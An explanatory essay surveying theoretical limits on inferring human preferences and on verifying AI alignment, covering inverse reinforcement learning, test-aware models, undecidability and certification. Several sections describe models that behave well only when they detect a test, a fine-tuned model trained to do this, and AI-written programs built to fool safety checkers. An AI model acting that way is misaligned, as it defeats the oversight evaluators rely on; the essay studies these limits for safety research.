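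"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) measures the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running the simplest pair that fits a person gives that person's policy, and a few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of three other pairs. The first is a planner that follows the policy as a fixed rule, with no preferences. The second is a planner that maximises a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third is an anti-rational version of the second, with the signs reversed so that the planner minimises its reward. All three are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

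The second of these looks sensible for the diner, but it is absurd when applied to a whole life, because it implies that people want every mistake they make. Someone who trips on the stairs, for example, would have wanted to fall.

The sign reversal also works on the correct explanation, whatever it is. Reversing all the person's preferences and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given leaves the behaviour the same and adds hardly any code. The exact amount depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single 0 stood for the right answer, so the results apply only to languages that can briefly express steps like reversing a sign. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because a rule-follower runs about as fast as the policy itself.

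Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, though they call this a conjecture. It would have to include the exact size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to sway them less for wine. Armstrong later argued more briefly, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, so the rest must come from another source.

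Inferring goals from behaviour also requires what the two authors call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People judge each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational diner. Armstrong thinks two bits of information would exclude all three absurd explanations, but others would take their place, such as a diner who follows a rule on weekdays and has tastes at weekends.

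The assumptions might still be brief. Armstrong suggests that, for an AI system that understands human concepts, it might be nearly enough to say "look through this collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true". This is more practical now that language models are trained on so much psychology. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the extra information comes from psychologists' conclusions about people as well as from people's behaviour.

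### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the argument proves too much, because it would also show that simplicity is no guide to physics, which few people believe. Physicists split events into laws and initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour into a planner and a reward, and that split has absurd versions too. The universe might have started as an empty void, with a single law that everything in our history then happens. Or the initial conditions might already contain the whole history, with laws that do nothing. Anyone with the simplest account of history could construct either version in a few more lines.

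Kokotajlo also attacked the conjecture, arguing that the sensible explanation of a person is complicated because the person's behaviour is complicated. If brains really do contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them, perhaps no shorter program could produce that behaviour. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each would have to include the sensible one plus something to disguise it.

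Armstrong replied that the sensible explanation produces both the person's behaviour and a measure of how biased each action is, so it ought to need a longer program than the behaviour alone. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the conclusion, because if the sensible explanation is the shortest way to produce the behaviour, producing the biases as well adds no length. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from behaviour to biases, but said that nobody had found one. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger on this point, since Armstrong's conjecture remains unproved. Like Armstrong, though, Kokotajlo doesn't think simplicity will be enough, partly because the workings of a brain probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

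Armstrong's other answer, which is much stronger, is that even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, the same explanation with its signs reversed would be about equally simple. Kokotajlo replied that one can add a pointless twist to any theory, and that a search for the simplest theory will pass over the twisted version because it is longer. But it is hard to say whether the sensible explanation or the reversed one has the twist. A program that picks the highest number is no shorter than one that picks the lowest, so the cake and salad explanations tie on simplicity.

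If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge, their predictions would stay the same, because they use the theory as a whole. But an AI system that infers someone's goals in order to pursue them more competently keeps the inferred reward and discards the planner. If both have the wrong sign, the system will pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that the split is needed to answer counterfactual questions, such as what the diner would order if they were better at getting what they want. Predicting what the diner will actually order doesn't require it, since all three explanations give the right answer. Shah accepted that simplicity alone might not give physicists laws they could use for counterfactuals either. But he thought the universe probably does run on simple laws that hold whatever the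 initial conditions, whereas he would be astonished if human behaviour came from maximising a reward in people's heads.

Experiments also help physicists more than they help someone inferring goals from behaviour. Physicists can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory, which soon rules out a law that merely lists what has happened. The equivalent here would be to give the diner a different reward function and watch how the diner pursued it. An experimenter can offer money for choosing salad, but the result reveals something about the diner's planner only if the diner wants the money, which is a normative assumption. Asking the diner has the same problem because, as Armstrong pointed out, a statement is one more action, and someone has to decide whether it is true.

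Kokotajlo is therefore right that the paper doesn't show the sensible explanation to be unusually complex, and Armstrong is right that behaviour and simplicity can't determine the direction of someone's preferences. Adding a very weak assumption would determine the direction, though, so the theorem counts more against learning values with no assumptions than against methods that state theirs.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

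Other uncertainties about a reward make no difference to anyone. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does a change called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and change the reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ as follows:

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay.

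Suppose γ is 0.9 and somebody walking home from work can stop at a café. Let Φ be 5 at the café and 0 everywhere else. Going into the café adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Leaving subtracts 5, but one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5. The two cancel, and the café is no more attractive than before. The same happens on every route, leaving only −Φ for the starting point, which is the same whatever the person does next.

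Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Confusing a reward function *R* with its shaped version *R*′ therefore doesn't change which policies are best, as long as the discount factor γ is right. Confusing *R* with −*R* is much more serious, although both are failures of identifiability.

### What extra data can settle

An observer who already knows how the planner works can learn a lot about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a person who usually picks better actions but with some randomness. Formally, the person maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how random they are. For a given policy π, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

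*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s*′)],

where E is the average over the situations that might come next. The function *v* gives the value of being in each situation, including everything that may follow, and it can be anything at all. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are forty rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only three independent numbers per situation, or thirty altogether. The ten left over are the values of *v*.

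The observer can't tell immediate rewards from future ones. Someone who walks through a café every evening may like the café or may be taking a short cut. Moving the café to another street would show which. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the observer sees behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. However, the environments have to differ in the right ways, and if they barely meet that condition, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

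Later work has added detail without removing the need for extra data or assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions. In a single environment, potential shaping and the rewards for things that never happen remain unknown. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to learn a reward that works in another. In one example with two small grids, a reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

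Another approach is to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two standard rules for choosing, one from economics and one from machine learning, and *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the true reward obeys such a rule. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards with a simple structure, such as ones with few non-zero entries. These methods can produce a unique answer, but it is the person's own reward only if that reward fits the rule.

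These results would not help with the diner, because an anti-rational salad-lover who moves to a new restaurant will still order cake. The results all assume that the observer knows the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not make that assumption.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a slightly wrong model can lead an observer to infer a very different reward function from the true one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every policy in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, and so can a slight error about what actions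 lead to.

The walk home shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when it is really 0.89. Going into the café still adds 4.5, but leaving it now subtracts only 0.89 × 5 = 4.45, so each visit has a net gain of 0.05. Φ can be any size, and if it is 5,000 at the café, the net gain is 50 per visit. A system that maximised this reward might send the person back to the café all day. On the observer's assumptions, a Φ of 5,000 fits the data exactly as well as a Φ of 5.

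Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. Someone who picks cake over salad 50.1% of the time slightly prefers cake, while someone who picks it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers salad. Telling them apart would take an enormous number of observed choices, yet on this scale their preferences are opposites. Misjudging how random a person's choices are, however, does no harm in the standard models.

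These are worst-case results, and some of the cases are less worrying than they look. Serving salad to the first diner would be a very small mistake. The café example depends on an implausible reward, which an observer could exclude by assuming that nobody cares about cafés that much. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards like this might avoid some of their results, provided the true reward isn't excluded. They also acknowledge that their measure of distance is demanding. They still think it will be very hard to guarantee accurate results in practice, and they recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other evidence.

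Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mentions that the model of the person could be improved by adding known biases by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning it from data faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again unless some normative assumptions are added.

How much this matters depends on how people use the inferred reward. Google Maps can suggest routes much like those drivers already take, and its engineers can find out whether people like them. A system that searches hard for the highest possible reward is riskier because it will tend to find cases where the inferred reward is too high, even if those cases almost never occur in ordinary life. A later section describes experiments on this.

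### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers who test a model have a similar problem. They see how it behaves and want to know whether it would behave well elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that can pick up clues that they are in a test, such as standard wording or formatting. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester sees only a finite set of interactions.
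- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on such clues.
- Two of the possible models behave identically in everything the tester sees, but differently elsewhere.

Those two models behave identically in the test, so they produce identical data and the tester can't tell them apart.

The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The password example in the last section also satisfies it, even though that model needn't recognise tests. The clues add a reason to doubt that more testing will help, because a test with a million questions is no better than one with a thousand if the model can recognise both.

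A simulation in the same paper illustrates how large the gap can be. A program has to cross a grid without falling into lava, and all 1,000 test layouts have guardrails along the bridge. One version always avoids the lava. The other avoids the lava when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In these tests, the first version failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

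Santos-Grueiro also gives a limit on this gap, and the limit is more useful to testers than the theorem. If *I* is the information that the clues carry about whether the model is in a test, then the probability of any given behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most √(2*I*). For example, suppose tests and real use are equally common and the clues let a model guess correctly 57% of the time which one it is in. Then *I* is about 0.01 and the difference is at most 14 percentage points. With no clues, there could be no difference. Making tests look more like real use therefore reduces the risk, even though the number of tests stays finite.

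To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and one meaning "comply" when they announced ordinary use. It did this correctly on every new prompt, as long as the announcement used the same words as in training.

When the announcements were reworded, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). In two thirds of all cases it gave neither label. When it did give one, it nearly always gave "refuse", whichever situation the announcement described. Santos-Grueiro treats this as further evidence that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to slightly different conditions. But the result also suggests that the model had learned to respond to particular sentences rather than to the idea of being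 tested, so a tester who reworded the instructions would quickly have noticed something odd.

The experiment doesn't show how common such models are. Santos-Grueiro argues that the training was so easy that nobody can rely on an inductive bias towards simpler models to prevent this behaviour. That claim is too strong, because he rewarded exactly this behaviour. The result shows that someone could easily make such a model on purpose, but it is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces. A later section looks at evaluation awareness in released models.

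Santos-Grueiro's conclusions are mostly modest. He says that tests remain indispensable for finding faults, and that a model that passes isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. Passing shows that the model is among those that behave well under the test conditions, which may be enough for a low-stakes decision. He also accepts that tests might identify a model's policy uniquely if the possible models were much simpler, for instance too simple to respond to context.

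### What looking inside would change

The shared-limit reply is weakest here, because rival tools may not share the limit. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only methods that rely solely on a model's inputs and outputs. Like Amodei, he suggests studying the model's internal activity as well, though he doesn't claim that present interpretability tools can guarantee anything. Even so, the theorem is a reason to add white-box methods to behavioural tests.

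Internal access helps less with inferring preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which will win unless Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two goals that are opposites in this situation. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will.

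If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But the reader would have to be sure that the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and the variables in Alice's brain have no labels. Access to her internals provides more evidence than her behaviour alone, but someone still has to interpret it.

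All methods that learn preferences from behaviour alone need normative assumptions, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another. But their assumptions may differ, in which case they may fail for different people. For example, a method that assumes people mean what they say will be wrong about those who deceive themselves, and one that assumes people choose what they want will be wrong about addicts. When the two methods disagree, a developer at least knows that one of the assumptions has failed. Behavioural tests are less likely to give such a warning if they all look like tests, which is a reason to include some real users' requests.

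## No-free-lunch and undecidability theorems

Two older groups of theorems apply more broadly than the proofs about behaviour. The no-free-lunch theorems cover every method of learning from examples. The undecidability theorems, which derive from Turing's, cover every method of predicting what programs will do, including methods that read the code. Both groups therefore limit interpretability as well as behavioural tests.

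### Learning when anything is possible

David Wolpert proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. They concern supervised learning, in which a program is trained on some inputs with their correct labels and then labels the rest.

Suppose a developer is training a filter to allow or refuse requests to a chatbot, and requests differ only in whether they are dangerous or harmless and whether they come from a tester or a real user. That makes four kinds of request and 2⁴ = 16 ways to label them "allow" or "refuse". The filter is trained on the correct labels for three kinds, which rules out 14 of the 16. The remaining two disagree about the fourth kind. If both are equally likely, the filter's label for that kind has a 50% chance of being wrong, whether it follows the pattern in the examples or does the opposite.

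*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a similar example. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the previous mornings. There are 128 possible prediction methods and eight possible sequences of breakfasts. Every method makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three sequences, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

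In general, for any learning algorithm *A* that has not seen every possible input, and for two labels,

E[error of *A* on unseen inputs] = ½,

where the average E gives every possible learning problem the same weight. The theorem leaves out the inputs from training because, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, an algorithm's ability to reproduce them is usually of no interest. (Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed the name "no free lunch" for their theorem about goals.)

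The no-free-lunch result depends mostly on giving every possible labelling equal weight. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each label, so the labels already seen don't help predict the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this is much the same as assuming that learning is impossible. They draw the weaker conclusion that no algorithm working from data alone does well in every situation, so each one needs an inductive bias that somebody has to justify.

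### Guarantees that depend on a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms take a model as input along with the data. A model here is a set of candidate rules that the user thinks worth considering. Learning theory can then guarantee that the algorithm will do nearly as well as the best rule in the set.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 candidate rules for the filter and 10,000 correctly labelled requests, drawn at random from the requests that the filter will meet in use. By a standard bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every one of *K* rules on *n* examples is within

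√(ln(2*K*/δ) / 2*n*)

of its true error rate. At 99% confidence this comes to about 2.5 percentage points. If the developer picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, it will therefore be at most about 5 points worse than the best of the thousand. Picking the rule that makes the most mistakes carries no such guarantee. This is how learning theory can recommend one procedure over the other, even though Wolpert's theorem ranks them equal.

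If all thousand rules are bad, being close to the best of them is worth little, but the developer will find out, because even the best will make many mistakes on the examples. The developer will have more trouble finding out whether next year's requests will differ from the examples. The bound assumes that both come from the same distribution, which no amount of past data can confirm.

### Simple rules, good and bad

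Most of the ways to label a million inputs have no pattern, and fewer than one in a million could be produced by a computer program at least 21 bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that real data are far more regular than this, and that neural networks are likewise biased towards simple patterns. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models assigned higher probability to simple sequences even before training. No-free-lunch theorems average over all possible labellings, most of them patternless, so they are a poor guide to how networks perform on real data.

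That is a good answer to anyone who says there is no reason to trust a learned model. Safety needs something more specific, because the behaviour that developers fear may also be simple. Suppose all the dangerous requests in the filter's training data came from testers, and all the harmless ones came from real users. A rule that flags dangerous requests and a rule that flags requests from testers would then fit the data equally well.

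| Request | In the training data? | "Refuse dangerous requests" | "Refuse testers' requests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, from a tester | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, from a user | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Dangerous, from a user | No | Refuse | Allow |
| Harmless, from a tester | No | Allow | Refuse |

Each rule depends on a single feature, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favour either. The developer could eliminate the bad rule by adding some harmless requests from testers, but "refuse dangerous requests from testers" would still fit. That rule is only slightly more complicated than the right one, and the difference may or may not affect what a network learns. Santos-Grueiro's small language model learned a rule of this sort easily, though only because he rewarded it for doing so. Goldblum and colleagues explain why networks find patterns that generalise, but their argument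 doesn't show that the safe pattern is simpler than the unsafe one.

### Rice's theorem

The undecidability theorems present an obstacle beyond a shortage of examples, because they hold even for a checker that has the complete program and unlimited time. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, generalises Turing's result. It applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem covers "never harms anyone" but not "is under a thousand lines long".

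*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct proof that harm is undecidable. The proof starts by assuming there is a checker that always correctly determines whether a program will harm people.

1. Take any program *T* and input *I*, where somebody wants to know whether *T* ever stops.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
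3. Ask the checker about the new program. It is harmful exactly when *T* stops.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. Engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but the paper rejects restricting a superintelligence in this way because it would have to take in the state of the whole world to help with epidemics or climate change.

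Their title is stronger than their theorem, which shows that no algorithm can sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show that any particular AI system is impossible to check or contain. They also accept that approximate methods might leave only "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That would be good enough for a power grid operator who can tolerate one chance in a thousand. Nobody knows how to achieve it for an advanced AI system, but Rice's theorem isn't the reason.

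### Three requirements for a certificate

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no alignment checker can be sound, complete and tractable if it has to cover every system in a broad class and every input that a system might receive. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, a complete checker never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable checker finishes in a reasonable time.

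For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete. Agarwal notes that deployed language models can't run every program because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision. For ordinary neural networks, checking is instead NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, any checker that is always right will take impractically long on some networks.

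The rest of the argument is about evidence. Agarwal imagines a system defined by one number θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the others, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester whose questions all fall elsewhere can't tell them apart. Agarwal concludes that a sound checker with *n* questions must wrongly reject all the aligned systems in some interval at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide.

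This result is less damaging than it looks. A tester who knows that the standard is 0.05 can ask about that input, and one answer will settle every case except θ = 0.05 itself. The minimum failure rate holds only if someone sets the standard after seeing which questions the tester has chosen. A tester who can read θ doesn't need to ask any questions. The proof assumes that the tester sees only outputs, so, like Santos-Grueiro's theorem, it doesn't cover white-box methods.

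Agarwal's own experiment tested a white-box method on a small network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The checker used the network's weights to calculate limits on its output for a whole area at once. It certified areas of up to 49% of the square, each containing infinitely many inputs, but its results were inconclusive for areas of 64% or more.

That checker is fast and sound but incomplete. Giving up speed instead allows exact verification, which Agarwal considers practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. Giving up soundness leaves ordinary testing, which is how Agarwal classifies all current alignment evaluations. For a developer worried about safety, completeness is usually the least harmful of the three to give up, because rejecting a safe model costs money, while approving a dangerous one may do much more damage. But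 a checker that rejects nearly every useful model won't stay in use for long.

### Finite machines that rewrite themselves

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check a system by going through every state it could be in. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts this for any one fixed system but notes that the search may be hopeless in practice. Chess, for example, is finite but has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

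The paper's theorem covers all possible finite configurations. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of a standard logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures, so no algorithm can certify safety properties across every finite configuration. A company running one model on its own hardware doesn't need such an algorithm, because it has only a few configurations to consider.

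The paper argues that more is needed because an AGI might rewrite itself into any of them. It proves that if the rewriting is unrestricted enough, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Testing after each change may not help either. If version *t* of a system behaves well on inputs 0 to *t* and badly on all later ones, and testers check version *t* only on inputs 0 to *t*, every version will pass despite being unsafe. The paper does not suggest that this is likely to happen by accident.

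A developer can avoid the theorem by allowing only certain kinds of change. The developer can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before restarting it, but this takes time and still requires a method of checking.

Handing the job to another AI doesn't solve the problem, according to the paper, because a supervisor able to judge everything an AGI might do would itself have to be an AGI, and just as hard to certify. This is too pessimistic if the supervised system has to prove that its actions are safe, since a simple program can check proofs it could never find. The paper considers this arrangement but objects that the system couldn't take safe actions whose proofs were too complicated.

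### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and it must support every decision with finite evidence that a machine can check. The theorem covers all programs, with no limit on how long they run.

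Suppose the only rule is that a program must never open a safe. If a program opens it, a record of the run up to that point proves the violation. But no record of a closed safe can prove that it will stay closed. A checker that makes no mistakes can therefore eventually identify every program that breaks the rule, but not every program that follows it. If the rule is instead that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, or that every request must eventually get an answer, such a checker can't do either.

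The difficult programs can be very short. One example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. Any rulebook that makes no mistakes also fails to certify a safe program with the instruction "if this rulebook certifies me, open the safe; otherwise do nothing". Certifying the program would be a mistake, because it would then open the safe. The rulebook therefore doesn't certify it, and the program does nothing.

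A time limit makes every case decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment) until time runs out. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that, since a program could compute the gatekeeper's verdict on it and then do the opposite. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them in this way, and only the one that ran each program for the full time was always right.

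Random programs were far easier to check. About 1.6% of the 2.2 million tested were unsafe. At the longest length tested, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle says these percentages don't carry over to code written by AI agents, because the programs were random strings of instructions. The results do suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately.

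The gatekeeper also doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle shows how several mechanisms already in use avoid the theorem by meeting a weaker requirement.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier, for operating-system extensions | Admits only programs that it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
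| Ethereum's "gas" budget | Limits the computation in each transaction | Programs that need longer |
| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it | A verdict in advance |
| Proof-carrying code | Demands a checkable proof with every program | Safe programs that come without a proof |

### Building systems that are easier to check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend restricting the AI system from the start. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, which developers don't have to build. If a system always stops after a limited number of steps and its inputs have a fixed length, its alignment is decidable, because someone could try every input.

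A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. A 100-character prompt, at 8 bits per character, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Melo and colleagues recognize this and suggest aiming for closer to 2⁸⁰ possibilities, but checking that many at a billion per second would still take one computer about 38 million years.

Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding approach, checking each output as it appears. A function called a judge evaluates the input and output, and if it rejects the output, the system gives a harmless stock answer instead. The combined system is then certain to satisfy the judge. Filters that block a chatbot's harmful answers already work roughly like this, but developers train them on examples, so they make mistakes. As Melo and colleagues say, the main difficulty is defining the judge. They also warn that running a model in a loop, as agents do, can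 destroy the guarantee. The agent may never stop, and a judge that approves single outputs may miss their combined effect. Ending the whole run after a fixed number of steps would at least ensure that it stops.

Nayebi, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, reaches a similar recommendation by a different route. Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation in which *N* agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages until they nearly agree about *M* objectives. If they have to agree to within ε, then in the worst case the number of bits they exchange must grow at least in proportion to

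*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε).

By this measure, doubling the number of objectives at least doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. This holds even if all the agents are rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits on computation, the requirement can also grow exponentially with the number of situations that matter, especially if some are rare. Nayebi concludes that in a large enough world, some cases where the reward is wrong will always go undetected.

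Nayebi proposes getting around this by requiring agreement on less. Developers can focus on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous and choose a short list of objectives. One such list is meant to make a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, the system should defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and do its task. The order is strict, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that a system with these priorities is corrigible, and that small errors in learning them increase the risk of failure only proportionally.

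These proposals avoid the impossibility results by restricting the system, so someone has to show that the real system fits the restriction. Sometimes this is easy. For example, an operating system can stop any program after an hour. The developer has to make sure that the program can't reset the clock or start a copy elsewhere, but doesn't need to understand how it works. Restrictions on a system's goals are much harder to confirm. Nayebi's proof applies to an agent that has those five priorities in that order, but a language model that behaves as if it had them during training might have others. How well the scheme would work with language models is an open question.

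Developers can enforce some restrictions on inputs but not others. They can reject any prompt above a certain length, but they can't ensure that next year's users resemble this year's. Agarwal thinks making a certified region cover the inputs a system will receive is harder than the verification itself. Guarantees from learning theory may also fail to cover those inputs.

### What the reply achieves here

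The shared-limit reply defends one tool against another most strongly when the objection rests on these theorems. An auditor who rejects black-box tests because of Rice's theorem would have to reject interpretability too. The evidence half of Agarwal's argument is an exception. It covers only checkers that see only outputs, so it gives a reason to prefer methods that read the weights. Sandboxes and runtime monitors are also exempt from the shared limit, because they block the harmful action without having to predict it.

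Whether the hard cases turn up depends largely on who writes the programs. A company checking its own employees' code will rarely encounter a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A capable AI system that knows how the checker works could write one deliberately. Training could also produce similar programs unintentionally, if a developer rewards a coding model whenever its programs pass a fast checker.

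The theorems provide almost no evidence for or against a particular system. Rice's theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, but if a developer has a hundred candidate models, it doesn't show whether any of them is such a program. To learn how many of the hundred have undetectable faults, the developer would need evidence about the models themselves.

Checkers that share this limit can fail on different programs, so another may catch a program written to fool one of them. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) states a theorem that for any list of alignment techniques, even an infinite one, there is a single policy that none of them can fully align. This would be more worrying, but taken literally it can't be right, because one technique would be to replace every system with a program that does nothing, which is useless but presumably not misaligned. The theorem needs a further condition,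 such as requiring the techniques to preserve a system's abilities, which the paper imposes in a related result.

An attacker can still defeat any fixed set of fast checkers by writing a program that runs them all and misbehaves only if every one approves. This requires knowing every checker, so a developer gains some protection by keeping at least one secret.

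## Proofs about explanations of a model's behaviour

The best-known theorem about explanations is much narrower than the undecidability theorems. It covers only methods with two particular properties, so the reply that every other method has the same problem is false.

The theorem is about feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, called a feature, by how much it contributed to a model's output. Features might be the income, savings and debts on a loan application, or the pixels in a photograph. A lender might use the scores to tell a rejected applicant what to change, or an auditor to check whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

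Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline, such as a typical applicant. SHAP swaps the baseline's features for the input's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each swap makes to the model's output. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's contribution along the way.

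Both methods are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores Φ*ⱼ* for a model *f* and an input *x* add up to the difference from the baseline,

Σ Φ*ⱼ*(*f*) = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)],

where E is the average over baseline inputs *X*. If a model gives an applicant 0.7 and gives baseline applicants 0.4 on average, the scores must add up to 0.3. A method is linear if, whenever a model just adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

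### The same score for opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature *t*, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model *f* is *f*(*t*) = *t*. Model *g* rises at slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at *t* = 0.75, then falls at slope 2, passing through 1 at *t* = 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score as the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. Integrated Gradients gives the same score for *g* by adding up the slopes (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1). Yet raising *t* slightly above 1 increases the output of *f* and decreases the output of *g*.

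A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The model may ignore the feature, or its output may rise and then fall back to where it started as the feature changes.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, which rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| *g*, which rises to 1.5 and then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
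| Rises to 1 at *t* = 0.5 and then falls | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.2 |

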